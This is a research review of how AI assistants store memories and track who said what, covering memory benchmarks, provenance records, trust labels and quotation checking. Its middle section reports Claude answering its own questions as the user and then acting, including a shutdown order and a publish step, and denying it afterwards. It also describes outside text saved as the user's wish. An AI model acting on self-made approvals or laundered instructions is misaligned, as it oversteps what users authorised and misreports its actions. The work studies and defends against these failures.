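Chen and colleagues tested six memory systems that developers can add to their own assistants. They did not test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The table gives the results as percentages, with the medium version before the slash and the long version after. Zep has no extraction scores because it offers no way to list everything it stored from a conversation.

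| System | Recall | Accuracy | False-memory resistance | Updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 / 3.2 | 60.9 / 46.0 | 56.8 / 87.7 | 74.0 / 98.5 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 / 2.2 | 61.9 / 41.3 | 55.7 / 88.4 | 75.2 / 98.4 |
| Memobase | 14.6 / 6.2 | 32.3 / 25.6 | 80.8 / 85.4 | 94.3 / 95.4 |
| MemOS | 74.1 / 81.9 | 59.6 / 43.8 | 44.9 / 28.9 | 37.5 / 34.5 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 / 53.0 | 60.8 / 29.7 | 51.8 / 36.9 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
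| Zep | not available | not available | not available | 52.3 / 62.1 |

Systems that remembered more of what users said also tended to store more things users hadn't said. MemOS had the highest recall and the lowest resistance in both versions. In the long version, the ranking by resistance is the reverse of the ranking by recall. A system that stored nothing would score 100% on resistance, so a high score alone doesn't show that a system works well. Mem0's resistance rose from 56.8% to 87.7% between the two versions mainly because it almost stopped storing anything about the user.

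A better test compares how often a system stores true statements (reference entries) and false ones (distractors). In the medium version, MemOS stored 74% of the reference entries and 55% of the distractors. The other four systems with extraction scores stored at least as large a share of the distractors as of the reference entries, so these figures give no sign that they were more likely to store what the user had said. Memobase, for example, stored 15% of the reference entries and 19% of the distractors.

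That comparison may be too harsh. A distractor resembles a true detail, so an entry about the true detail can partly match the distractor. Recall is also strict, and a weighted version that gives half credit for partial matches and counts important facts more heavily raises Mem0's score from 43% to 65%. Even so, MemOS, the best of the five systems at telling true details from distractors, failed to ignore more than half of the distractors.

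Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS. They could have favoured it without meaning to, for instance by writing reference entries like those it tends to produce. They did publish its poor resistance scores, but a test by people with no stake in any of the systems would be more convincing. The results also describe versions of the products from January 2026 or earlier.

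### Updates that the systems missed

People change their minds, so a system also has to revise what it has stored. One fictional user prefers Labradors until he visits a friend's golden retriever. Chen and colleagues counted such an update as correct if memory held all the new information and no longer listed the old preference as current. Only MemOS was correct more than half the time, with 62.1% in the medium version of the test. Mem0 scored 25.5% and Memobase 5.2%.

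No system replaced old information with something false in more than 1.2% of cases. Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a strength, because so few changes reached the updating stage. But their figures suggest that the systems were fairly reliable when they did act. Mem0 got 25.5% of the updates right and 0.45% factually wrong, so fewer than one in 50 of these clear-cut outcomes was wrong. The main fault was leaving the old version in place or recording nothing.

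The share of missed updates covers several failures. A system may not have noticed the change, may have recorded only part of it, or may have stored it correctly but not ranked it among the ten most relevant entries, which were the only ones the researchers checked. Memobase doesn't let developers set a number of entries, so the researchers limited it to 250 tokens of text, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

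In the running example, a missed update could harm the user by making the assistant do too little or too much. If the user says in October "Go ahead and write to recruiters" and the system misses it, the assistant will keep waiting. If the system misses the user's decision in August to stay in their current job, the assistant may keep suggesting vacancies. Storing the original words wouldn't solve this by itself, since the June remark would still be in the log.

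### From the stored entry to the answer

To test how memory affects answers, Chen and colleagues asked 3,467 questions about the fictional users. GPT-4o answered each one from the 20 entries the system retrieved or, with Memobase, from up to 500 tokens of text. In the medium version, 35.3% to 67.2% of the answers were correct, and 15.2% to 30.0% contained something false. Most of the rest left out necessary information.

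In 828 of the questions (24%), the user had never mentioned the detail asked about, so the correct response was that the answer was unknown. A system with an empty memory could have scored 24% by giving that response every time. Mem0 scored only slightly higher in the long version, at 28.1%.

The instructions for using the entries can also distort what the user said. All the prompts, which came from the memory systems' own developers, limited answers to about five or six words and told the model to be specific and avoid vague references to time. Being specific can help, as when the model uses an entry's date to work out which summer "after the summer" meant. But six words leave little room for "might" or "the user said", so a system could store the job remark accurately and still report it as a plan.

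Some questions have expected answers that go beyond what the user said. For a question about what new physical activity Martin might like to try, the expected answer is "Other extreme sports", because he has come to appreciate extreme sports. That is a sensible suggestion, but if the system saved it as a fact about Martin, it would be recording an inference, much like the entry about Nirvana.

### Why the two studies give such different pictures

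Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's memories faithfully represent most conversations, while Chen and colleagues describe systems that miss most updates and store many unsupported entries. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Dash and colleagues checked only what ChatGPT had saved and did not measure recall or missed updates.

The fair comparison is between GPT-4o's ratings of ChatGPT's entries and the accuracy scores in HaluMem. Even so, 91% of ChatGPT's entries were at least reasonable inferences, while the best accuracy score was 61.9%. Part of the gap may come from how much each system stored, since a system that saves only what stands out has fewer chances to be wrong. In conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it saved one entry for every 11 turns (a turn is one user message and the reply). In the medium version of HaluMem, Mem0 stored more than one entry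 for every two turns, and MemOS stored more than two per turn.

The conversations also differed. HaluMem's fictional users reveal about 11 facts worth remembering per session, and the researchers planted false details to mislead the systems. Real people mostly ask ChatGPT for things, and nobody plants mistakes in its replies. HaluMem is therefore a stress test, and its percentages don't predict how often an ordinary user will encounter an error.

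The gap nearly closes for the information that the systems were meant to keep. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy separately for entries on subjects in the reference list, and the five systems scored between 86% and 92% in the medium version. Entries on other subjects lowered the overall figure. For Mem0, the published totals imply that about 5,700 such entries averaged only 14%. It isn't clear how many of these were invented and how many GPT-4o scored too harshly, because the human annotators checked the reference material but not the scores. But the pattern suggests that systems make most of their errors when they store details of little importance, and that saving less could improve accuracy without losing much that matters.

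Neither study tests whether memory keeps the hedge and the instruction, the two parts of the job remark that are easiest to lose. HaluMem's instructions for scoring recall usually take off half the marks when a stored entry is hedged and the reference entry is definite, but they have no matching rule for an entry that drops a hedge. The benchmark sorts memories into facts about the user, events and relationships, with no category for instructions to the assistant. Dash and colleagues didn't measure changes in certainty or lost instructions either. Their results are good evidence that ChatGPT's older memory seldom contained made-up information about its users, but they can't show whether "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to" would still have been stored in October.

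## Confusion over who said what, and provenance records

An assistant can remember a sentence word for word and still act wrongly because it has lost track of who said it. "Write to three recruiters this week" is an instruction if the user typed it, a proposal if the assistant made it, and only advice if it came from a careers website. The assistant has to tell these cases apart during the conversation and later, when it works from summaries and memory entries.

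### How a model tells speakers apart

A typical chat format marks each message with special tokens around the name of the speaker's role and another token at the end. According to *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), a model can tell roles apart only by these markers and the order of the messages. In the paper's experiments, models trained to separate roles relied on position instead, treating text near the start of the input as instructions and later text as data. The researchers suspect that models handle the markers poorly because the markers are rare in pretraining data.

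Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether models register which messages are their own. They placed the same 150 texts in an assistant, a user or a system message, so that only the label differed, and compared the models' internal states, the numbers a model computes for each token. They describe a state h roughly as

h = c + m·u + ε,

where c is the content of the message, u is an internal mark for the model's own text, and ε is everything else. The switch m is 1 for an assistant message and 0 for any other. If a model has such a mark, its states for the assistant version stand apart, while those for the user and system versions lie close together.

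Of 25 open models, 13 had the mark, and only seven of those recognised their own messages when asked who wrote them. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the other messages. Models without the mark denied writing nearly all the messages attributed to them. Scores on a difficult science test were unrelated to this ability, so a capable model can still be bad at it.

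The researchers then edited the mark while leaving the written label in place. When they removed the mark, models claimed at most 7% of their own messages. When they copied it into a user's message, every edited model began to claim that message as its own, though to widely varying degrees. A correct label therefore doesn't help a model recognise its own text unless the model forms a mark from the label. These tests used short messages and open models, so they can't show how often Claude or ChatGPT loses track of the speaker in a long conversation.

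Speaker labels should also help a model decide which of two conflicting instructions to follow. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the text of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached 14 open models. In one test, the user's instruction conflicted with one in a saved memory note. When both were in the same message, the models followed whichever came first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23 to 63% of the time. In another test, the user's instruction conflicted with one in a tool result, which is text returned by a program the assistant had called. There, gpt-oss-120b followed the user 68.6% of the time, and Qwen3-14B did so 52.6% of the time when it answered without reasoning first.

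By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.9% of replies mentioned a conflict or hedged about it. The instructions concerned small technical choices, such as how to capitalise a field name, and a model might be more careful with a ban on contacting people. But a user who types "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to" can't assume that the assistant will follow that instruction over an old note or a search result, or that it will say so if it doesn't.

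### Claude's replies to itself

In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (January 2026) described asking Claude to preview an article and list its five worst errors. Claude found five typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In another session, Claude asked whether to rerun an incomplete flight search, answered "That's enough, thanks!" as if it were the user, and stopped.

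*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), a follow-up published in April, added cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an order to shut down a machine with an expensive AI processor, and then insisted that the user had given it. In another, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?", that is, whether to save its changes to the project's history, and treated its own question as the user's approval. These user reports, backed by screenshots and one transcript, show that the error happens, but not how often. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not again for months.

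People disagree about whether the model is at fault. Dwyer blamed the harness, the software that runs the model and assembles its context, and guessed that it was labelling Claude's internal reasoning as user messages. Readers then reported similar behaviour in other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT, often as the conversation neared the context window's limit. Young, who posts on the forum LessWrong, found that while monitoring training runs, Claude Code sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then acted on it.

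Young's observation suggests that the model causes the errors. A language model continues text, and in a transcript a user's answer normally follows the assistant's question, so the model may write that answer itself if nothing stops it. But the harness can also change the text a model receives. Willison (2026), a software developer, drew attention to a report in which Anthropic traced three other faults in Claude Code to the harness, one of which had repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. To settle the cause of the speaker errors, someone would need the exact tokens the model received, which would show whether Claude's message carried a user label or Claude had misread a correct label.

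The same error could lead the assistant to disregard the ban on contacting recruiters, if it asked "Shall I write to the recruiters now?" and then answered "Yes, go ahead" itself.

### Linked models that confuse their instructions

A model can also mistake another model's instructions for its own. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) linked two copies of the same model through their caches instead of having them exchange text as they would in ordinary chat. A cache holds the internal results that a model stores for text it has already processed. Each copy had read a card that gave it a priority for choosing a delivery service, such as speed for one and reliability for the other.

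When the two caches occupied the same positions, the receiving copy gave its partner's priority as its own in 49.3% of answers with Qwen3-4B and 49.1% with Llama-3.1-8B. It never made this error without the link. A model that ignored which priority belonged to which copy would also be wrong about half the time. Moving the partner's cache in front of the receiver's own reduced the errors to 5.0% in Qwen but only to 43.4% in Llama. Even Qwen still wasn't matching each priority to the right copy, because it also became worse at naming its partner's.

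The results for text were better. When the partner sent a written message signed with its name, neither model claimed the partner's priority as its own. Without the signature, Qwen did so in 14.6% of answers and Llama in none. However, both models then said in more than 40% of answers that they were now using the partner's priority, so a model can report its own instructions correctly and still follow someone else's.

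The experiment used two small models and an artificial task, so its error rates don't carry over to assistants, but it does give a reason not to rely on a model's own account. When Xu asked Qwen whether another participant's memory had been inserted into its own, Qwen said yes in 96.1% of answers when this was true and in 93.9% when the inserted memory was a copy of its own. Qwen's answers barely distinguished the two cases, and Claude's denial to Dwyer was no more reliable.

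### Suggestions and outside text saved as the user's wishes

An error about who said what can outlast the conversation if the assistant writes it into memory. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of histories from 50 customer-service conversations. In one version of each pair, the user stated a detail or decision. In the other, the same content came only from the assistant, a tool or an outside document, and the user never adopted it. Seven models then wrote memory entries under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory systems such as Mem0 and Letta.

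Let I(m) be the set of uses that a memory entry m implies, and P(s) the set of uses that its source s permits. An entry has too much authority if

I(m) ⊄ P(s),

which means that it implies at least one use that its source doesn't permit. If the assistant offered to approach three recruiters, an entry recording the offer lets it raise the idea again. "The user wants to contact three recruiters" implies that it may write to them.

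This error occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. The remaining combination avoided it by storing none of the claims that the user hadn't made. On average, the models left out 74.0% of such claims, stored 8.2% with the source intact and stored 17.8% with too much authority. They therefore gave too much authority to about two thirds of the ones they stored. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error rate, 5.2%, but it stored only 54.6% of what users had stated themselves.

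When the researchers told the models to keep a particular claim, without asking them to record its source, 55.8% of the claims gained too much authority. When they also asked the models to record who made the claim, any uncertainty and any endorsement by the user, the rate fell to 9.9%, and the models kept almost as many claims.

Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. If an assistant reads a web page or an email and saves part of it as the user's wish, that text can influence later sessions in which the original no longer appears. Zhan and colleagues call this authority laundering and note that the text need not be false or look like a command. A model's own judgement is a weak defence because, as Xu notes from other research, models identify who wrote a text by how it sounds rather than by its label.

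### Labels that limit what a memory can authorise

A safer approach is to give each memory entry a trust label that determines what the assistant may do with it. Zhan and colleagues labeled what the user stated "authorized", what the assistant stated "attested", and tool output "unendorsed". Only an authorized entry could justify a protected action, such as changing a booking. They gave seven models a memory entry and a task that depended on it, and counted how often the models took the protected action.

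| What the model received | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source named in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with the strictest label of any source in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim with a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source named and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

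When given only the claim, the models acted about equally often whether or not the user had authorised the action. Naming the source in the sentence helped only a little. The general warning roughly halved the rates of both authorised and unauthorised actions, so such a warning would weaken a real instruction as much as a false one. Correct labels reduced only the unauthorised actions, though they worked less well for GPT-5.4 mini, which still acted without authority in 33.1% of cases when given the claim and its label.

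The researchers also tested a complete system, in which a model identified the message that best supported each memory entry and software labelled the entry according to that message's role. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 to 0 in 350 trials, while authorised ones went from 139 to 140. Even with no failures in 350 trials, the true failure rate could still be nearly 1%, and possibly higher because the trials came from only 50 conversations.

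The test pairs omit an ordinary case, in which the user turns the assistant's suggestion into a decision by agreeing to it. For example, the assistant asks "Shall I write to these three recruiters?" and the user answers "Yes". The assistant supplied the content of the decision and the user authorized it, so a label based on either message alone would be wrong.

A label also has no effect if the model ignores it. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave open models 450 tasks, changing only whether a claim came from a trusted or an untrusted source. The models chose a different action in 5.4% of cases the researchers classed as competing and 1.7% of those they classed as supporting. The rates may be low partly because the models ignored the claim in both versions. Even so, it is safer for the software to check the label and block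 the action than to rely on the model to consider it.

### A provenance record for the recruiter instruction

With only three trust labels, an assistant can't answer a user who asks, "When did I say that?" A provenance record gives more detail about where a text came from and what has happened to it since. Suppose the user typed the two sentences about the job and the recruiters on 12 June 2026, as the seventh message of a conversation, and the assistant replied, "Shall I list some recruiters for you to approach?" The table gives records for three possible memory entries.

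| Field | Instruction | Guess | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to." | "The user may want to keep the job search from their employer." | "The assistant offered to list recruiters." |
| Speaker | User | Assistant | Assistant |
| Time | 12 June 2026, 09:14 | 12 June 2026, 09:15 | 12 June 2026, 09:15 |
| Turn | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Exact span | Characters 46–94 | Characters 46–94 | Characters 1–49 |
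| Type | Stated | Inferred | Suggested by the assistant |
| Parent text | Turn 7 | The instruction entry | Turn 8 |
| Transformation | Copied | Inferred | Paraphrased |
| Confirmation | Not needed | Not requested | No answer yet |

The speaker field should identify a specific person, because two people can share a name. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tested a single memory store built from ten conversations in which some speakers shared a name. For questions about those speakers, 54% of the prompts contained a fact from someone else's conversation. Filtering by the person in the conversation reduced this to 30% without losing relevant facts. For assistants that take notes in meetings, *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) warns that a misattributed word can attach a preference or commitment to the wrong person, and recommends giving each speaker one identity across all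 recordings.

The turn and span fields point to the original words, while the parent field gives the text from which the system made the entry. These differ for the guess because the assistant based it on a stored entry. If the user deletes the instruction or says the assistant misunderstood it, the system can use the parent field to find the guess based on it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tested a related idea with agents that check whether something is fit to publish. Recording the reasons for each verdict was nearly as safe as checking everything again and needed 37% fewer checks, but this held only as far as the agent had recorded its reasons.

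The confirmation field keeps the assistant from mistaking silence for agreement. If the user answers "Yes" to the offer, the system adds that reply to the record, which then shows that the content came from turn 8 and the approval from turn 9. If the user says in October, "Go ahead and write to recruiters", the system stores this as a new entry linked to the June instruction it ends. The June entry stays unchanged, and the assistant can see that the ban applied from June to October.

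Developers don't need to invent a vocabulary for such records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the body that maintains many of the web's technical specifications, provides these terms:

- An entity is a thing with fixed aspects, as Dublin Core, an organisation that works on standards for describing data, summarises it. The user's message and each memory entry are entities.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Copying, paraphrasing and compaction are activities.
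- An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. Here the agents are the user and the assistant.
- A derivation links an entity to the earlier one from which someone or something made it.

If a memory entry came from a summary of the June conversation, one derivation would link the entry to the summary and another would link the summary to turn 7. An entity has fixed aspects, so an assistant that rewrites a memory creates a new entity and leaves the old one unchanged. ChatGPT's original note about the Singapore trip, for example, would remain after the later rewrite. The standard's core terms don't cover whether the user stated, implied or confirmed something, so developers have to add fields for that.

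A derivation also doesn't prove that an entry is right. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates influence from support, because a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. The offer in the table might lead the assistant to look up recruiters, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the user wanted them.

### What provenance has added in tests

Developers have begun to build parts of such a record into memory systems, but few tests isolate what it contributes. In August 2026, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, described a system that gives each stored item x the record

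π(x) = ⟨origin, time, evidence⟩,

where the evidence is a link back to a conversation, file or other source. The system may cite only items that it has opened, and it should decline to answer if they don't support a reply. It answered 95.60% of questions correctly on LongMemEval and 93.60% on LoCoMo, two tests of memory for long conversations.

These scores don't show that provenance helped, because Zhu and Wu didn't test a version of the system without it. Mastra, the next-best system on LongMemEval, scored 94.87%, about four questions lower out of 500, although Zhu and Wu say it deletes outdated observations and doesn't link the rest to their sources. The rival scores also came from different test set-ups. The origin field has a single value for all dialogue, so it doesn't distinguish the user from the assistant, although the system's searches can filter by speaker.

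Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) required a stricter link in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*. Their system, MEMIR, stores verbatim spans separately from claims, and every claim must cite at least one span. It averaged 48.3% on the BEAM-100K test, compared with 40.7% for the best rival. In the instruction-following category, the closest to remembering a side constraint, it scored 65.6% against 64.5%. It did worse than several rivals on LoCoMo questions that combine facts from different places, scoring 70.2% against 74.8% for the best of them. MEMIR differs from its rivals in many other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of the links either.

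A September 2026 study did separate the effects. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, used 2,000 questions about artificial records of agents operating a computer. Let G be all the text that the researchers had marked as evidence for a question, and R the text that the system retrieved, up to 2,048 tokens. A question counted as fully supported if

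G ⊆ R,

meaning that the retrieved text contained all of the evidence. When the researchers divided the agents' tool inputs and outputs into fixed-length windows, which could run across several records, 58.8% of questions were fully supported. Dividing the same text at the boundaries between records raised this to 72.8%, partly because the pieces were shorter and more of them fitted within the limit. Adding typed links, such as one from a tool's output to a later action that reused it, raised it to 78.4%.

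The links helped most when the evidence was scattered. They added 12.8 percentage points for questions that needed several separate facts and 5.4 for questions that led from one event to another. For questions about a single fact, the gain was 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. With a limit of only 256 tokens, the links slightly reduced the amount of evidence the system retrieved. The researchers couldn't establish that the links improved answers. In a small follow-up, accuracy was 77.8% with links and record boundaries and 71.8% with ordinary windows, but the uncertainty range for the difference started at zero.

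The ban on contacting recruiters is a single fact in one place, so these results give little reason to think that links would help an assistant find it. Links might help with a question such as "Did I ever lift that ban?", whose answer depends on both the June instruction and the October reply. This is a guess, because all the evidence in the study came from tools rather than user messages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests a complete chain of provenance.

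### Errors that a provenance record can contain

A model that fills in the fields will sometimes make mistakes. In the complete system that Zhan and colleagues tested, the automatic labels matched the reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memory entries. They gave 0.6% of the entries, or about 27, too much authority and 0.7% too little. Too little authority can also do harm, for instance if the assistant treats the user's ban as its own suggestion and ignores it.

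Copying the label from the conversation avoids this problem only if that label is correct. Suppose Claude wrote "Yes, go ahead" and the harness stored it as a user message. The provenance record would then list the user as the speaker, with a precise time and span, making the false approval look well documented. The application should set the speaker field when a message arrives, based on whether it came from the user's keyboard, the model or a tool. A model shouldn't be able to change the field afterwards.

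A correct label doesn't make a paraphrase accurate. "The user does not want to deal with recruiters" could carry the right speaker, time, turn and span and still misstate the ban. MEMIR requires every claim to cite a span, which makes checking possible, but someone still has to compare the claim with the span. Labels also can't restore details that the system never stored. In Zhan and colleagues' complete system, 94 of the 350 details that users had stated themselves never reached memory.

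### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

A provenance record is most useful if nobody can alter the texts it points to, which is a reason to keep permanent logs. But people also have rights over records about themselves. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, lets them require a company to correct inaccurate personal data and, in many circumstances, to erase it.

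Correction is the easier of the two to reconcile with a log. If a user gets the notice period in their contract wrong in June and corrects it later, the log still accurately shows what they said in June. The system can add the correction, link it to the earlier statement and use the new figure from then on. If the log attributes a sentence to the wrong speaker, however, the log itself is wrong, and the system should mark the error wherever the sentence appears.

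Erasure conflicts with permanent storage. Zhu and Wu say a strength of their system is that nothing in it is destructive. They also suggest that a future version should forget old items by giving them less weight, with "tombstones", markers that stand in for removed content, to preserve a trail for auditors. Giving an item less weight doesn't erase it, and even a tombstone can reveal too much if it describes what was removed, as "Deleted: remark about leaving current job" would.

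The same records can also make erasure more thorough. If the system recorded every step, it can start from the original message and delete everything derived from it, including guesses, so the user doesn't have to hunt for every copy of a remark. But the company may later be unable to show whether the user approved an action, because the evidence was in the deleted message.

Deleting a conversation can also remove an instruction that the user still wants. If the user erases the June chat, the ban on contacting recruiters disappears, but an entry about the job search may survive if it came from a different conversation. The assistant would then have a record of the search but not of the ban. Before deleting a chat, the system should tell the user which standing instructions came from it and ask whether to keep them.

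## Quotations checked against the transcript

Quotation grounding requires an exact quotation for each claim about what someone said, and software looks for that quotation in the source. This makes it easier to check whether a paraphrase is accurate, which a provenance record doesn't show. GopherCite, an early system that Menick, Trebacz and colleagues presented in 2022, supported its answers to questions with verbatim quotations.

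### How the check works

The model writes a claim, then adds a quotation and the number of the turn it came from. For example, it might write "The user has put contact with recruiters on hold", quote "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to", and give turn 7. Software then searches turn 7 for the quotation. If the words are there, an LLM judge or a person must check whether they support the claim, because that depends on meaning.

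A string search takes almost no computation, gives the same result every time and rejects a quotation that sounds right but doesn't match the transcript. The turn number limits the search to one turn, so it can't match the same words elsewhere in the conversation, such as in one of the assistant's replies. That turn's label identifies the speaker.

Developers have to decide how closely the quotation must match. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, accept three kinds of match between a quotation q and a source text T:

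- In an exact match, q appears in T character for character.
- In a normalised match, N(q) appears in N(T), where N is a function that removes differences of form. Theirs changes capitals to lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, reduces each run of spaces to one, and strips out bullets, table markup and reference numbers.
- In an elided match, q contains an ellipsis, and the pieces around it appear in T in the same order.

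Some normalisation is necessary. A phone may put a curly apostrophe in "Don't" where the model writes a straight one, so an exact search would reject a faithful quotation. But software that ignored all punctuation would treat "No recruiters, please" and "No, recruiters please" as the same.

Quotations with ellipses are riskier. Zhang and colleagues ignore any quoted piece shorter than ten characters, as long as at least two longer pieces remain. Under that rule, the software would accept "Please … contact any recruiters … until I tell you to" as a quotation from turn 7, because it would skip "Please", which the user never typed, and find the other two pieces in the right order. Matching every piece would catch the false "Please", but "contact any recruiters … I tell you to" would still pass. Most user statements are short enough to quote whole, so a checker for them can reject ellipses.

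### Invented quotations in print

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published false quotations that could have been caught by a string search of their supposed source. The article was about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library. He had turned down code from an AI agent, which then apparently published an attack on him. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the article attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that weren't there, including one with the words "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Ars Technica removed the article the same day, and its editor-in-chief later apologised.

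Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, took responsibility. He said he had been working with a fever and had tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract verbatim source material. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he mistook for the original. Harrison Dupré reports this account in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Shambaugh offered a different explanation in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. His blog blocks AI agents, so he guessed that a model had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations.

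A string search would have caught the error under either explanation, as long as the software could open the blog. If it can't open a source, it has to treat the quotation as unverified rather than skip the check. An assistant's quotations of its user are easier to check, because the application already has the transcript unless someone has deleted it.

The publisher Mediahuis suspended a senior journalist, Peter Vandermeersch, over a similar mistake. He had taken quotations from AI summaries, "trusting they were accurate", according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. Readers expect words in quotation marks to be exact, so a memory system should add the marks only after software has found the text in the transcript.

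### Four claims about the recruiter instruction

A claim can be false even when the quotation cited for it is exact. Suppose a model writes four claims about turn 7, in which the user typed "I might look for a new job after the summer. Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to."

| Claim | Quotation given | Found in turn 7? | Supported by the quotation alone? | Supported by the whole turn? |
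|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user doesn't want the assistant to contact recruiters until they say so. | "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user may look for a new job after the summer. | "I may start job-hunting once summer is over." | No | Not checked | Not checked |
| The user may look for a new job after the summer and wants to hide this from their employer. | "I might look for a new job after the summer." | Yes | In part | In part |
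| The user wants the assistant to contact recruiters. | "contact any recruiters" | Yes | Yes | No |

Three of the four quotations pass the string search. If the judge is given only the quotation, two of the four claims pass both checks, and one of them is the opposite of what the user asked for. If the judge is given the whole turn, only the first claim passes both.

If the user wrote "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to" and the model quotes only "contact any recruiters", the quotation matches the transcript but looks like a request. The model could also drop a hedge, quoting only "look for a new job after the summer" to support the claim that the user will do so. Software can prevent both errors by expanding every quotation to the full sentence before passing it to the judge.

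Even a full-sentence quotation can mislead. If the user types "Go ahead and write to recruiters. Wait until I've told my manager, though", the first sentence alone gives permission that doesn't yet apply. A reply such as "Yes" can't be understood without the question before it. The judge therefore needs the whole turn and often the one before it.

A true claim can fail the check because its quotation is wrong, as happened with the claim that the user may look for a new job. If the system searched turn 7 again and found "I might look for a new job after the summer", that claim would pass, bringing the total to two out of four.

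The claim about the employer needs a different remedy, because no sentence in the turn supports it. The system can delete the claim or store it separately as a guess. A judge that required full support would reject every guess, including useful ones, so entries marked as guesses need a looser test, such as whether the quotation gives a reason to suspect the claim is true.

### Copying the words or pointing to them

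A model that copies a quotation generates it token by token, as it does any other text, and can change a word. Instead, the model can give only the quotation's location in the transcript, and software can paste in the text from there. The pasted words can't differ from the transcript, though the model can still give the wrong location.

Claude offers this method to developers. Anthropic's *Citations* explains that the developer supplies documents and the system divides plain text into sentences. Claude's answer points to one or more consecutive sentences, and the software returns the passage with its position. Positions count from zero and the end position is exclusive, so the recruiter instruction would run from 45 to 94 in turn 7. Because the smallest unit is a sentence, Claude couldn't cite "contact any recruiters" without the "Don't".

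For transcripts, Anthropic recommends that developers define the units themselves. If each turn is one unit, a permission stays together with a condition in the next sentence that limits it, although anyone checking the claim has more to read. Developers can also attach a title and background information to each document. Claude can read these but can't cite them, so they are suitable for the date and speaker.

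OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* recommends a similar approach, in which the model gives an identifier and the developer's software finds the passage. Developers can let the model cite a whole document, a block of text or a range of lines. Line ranges are the most precise but the hardest for the model, so OpenAI suggests blocks for most systems. Its sample instructions tell the model never to invent an identifier, which is a reason for the software to confirm that each one exists.

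Some citation features don't identify a passage. In the sample output of OpenAI's file search tool, each citation gives a file's name, an identifier and a position. An OpenAI engineer said in *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?*, a thread on the company's forum, that the position shows where the citation belongs in the answer, not where the evidence is in the file. A user could learn from such a citation that a claim came from the June conversation, but would still have to find the sentence.

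In an earlier version of its guide, Anthropic guaranteed that every citation would contain a valid pointer to the documents supplied. Anthropic also reports that in its own tests, using pointers produced more of the relevant passages, with fewer wrong ones, than asking the model to write out quotations, though an independent comparison would be more convincing. The guarantee covers only the citations that Claude makes, and Anthropic warns that there may be few or none if a developer asks for only JSON, a structured data format. Memory software often stores entries in JSON, so it has to check that each one has a citation.

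### The claim funnel

Zhang and colleagues measured how many claims pass each stage of checking when models copy their own quotations. They had GPT-4o mini write 222 questions from four American medical guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Fourteen models received the same guideline sections for each question. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim passage after each claim.

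The researchers call the sequence of checks a claim funnel. Software first finds the claims that have a citation, then those with at least one quotation that matches the cited section. An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, decides whether the matching quotations support each claim in full, in part or not at all. The main result is

certified claim rate = (claims fully supported by matching quotations) / (all claims).

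The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that remained after each stage. The last column adds the claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a matching quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
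| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
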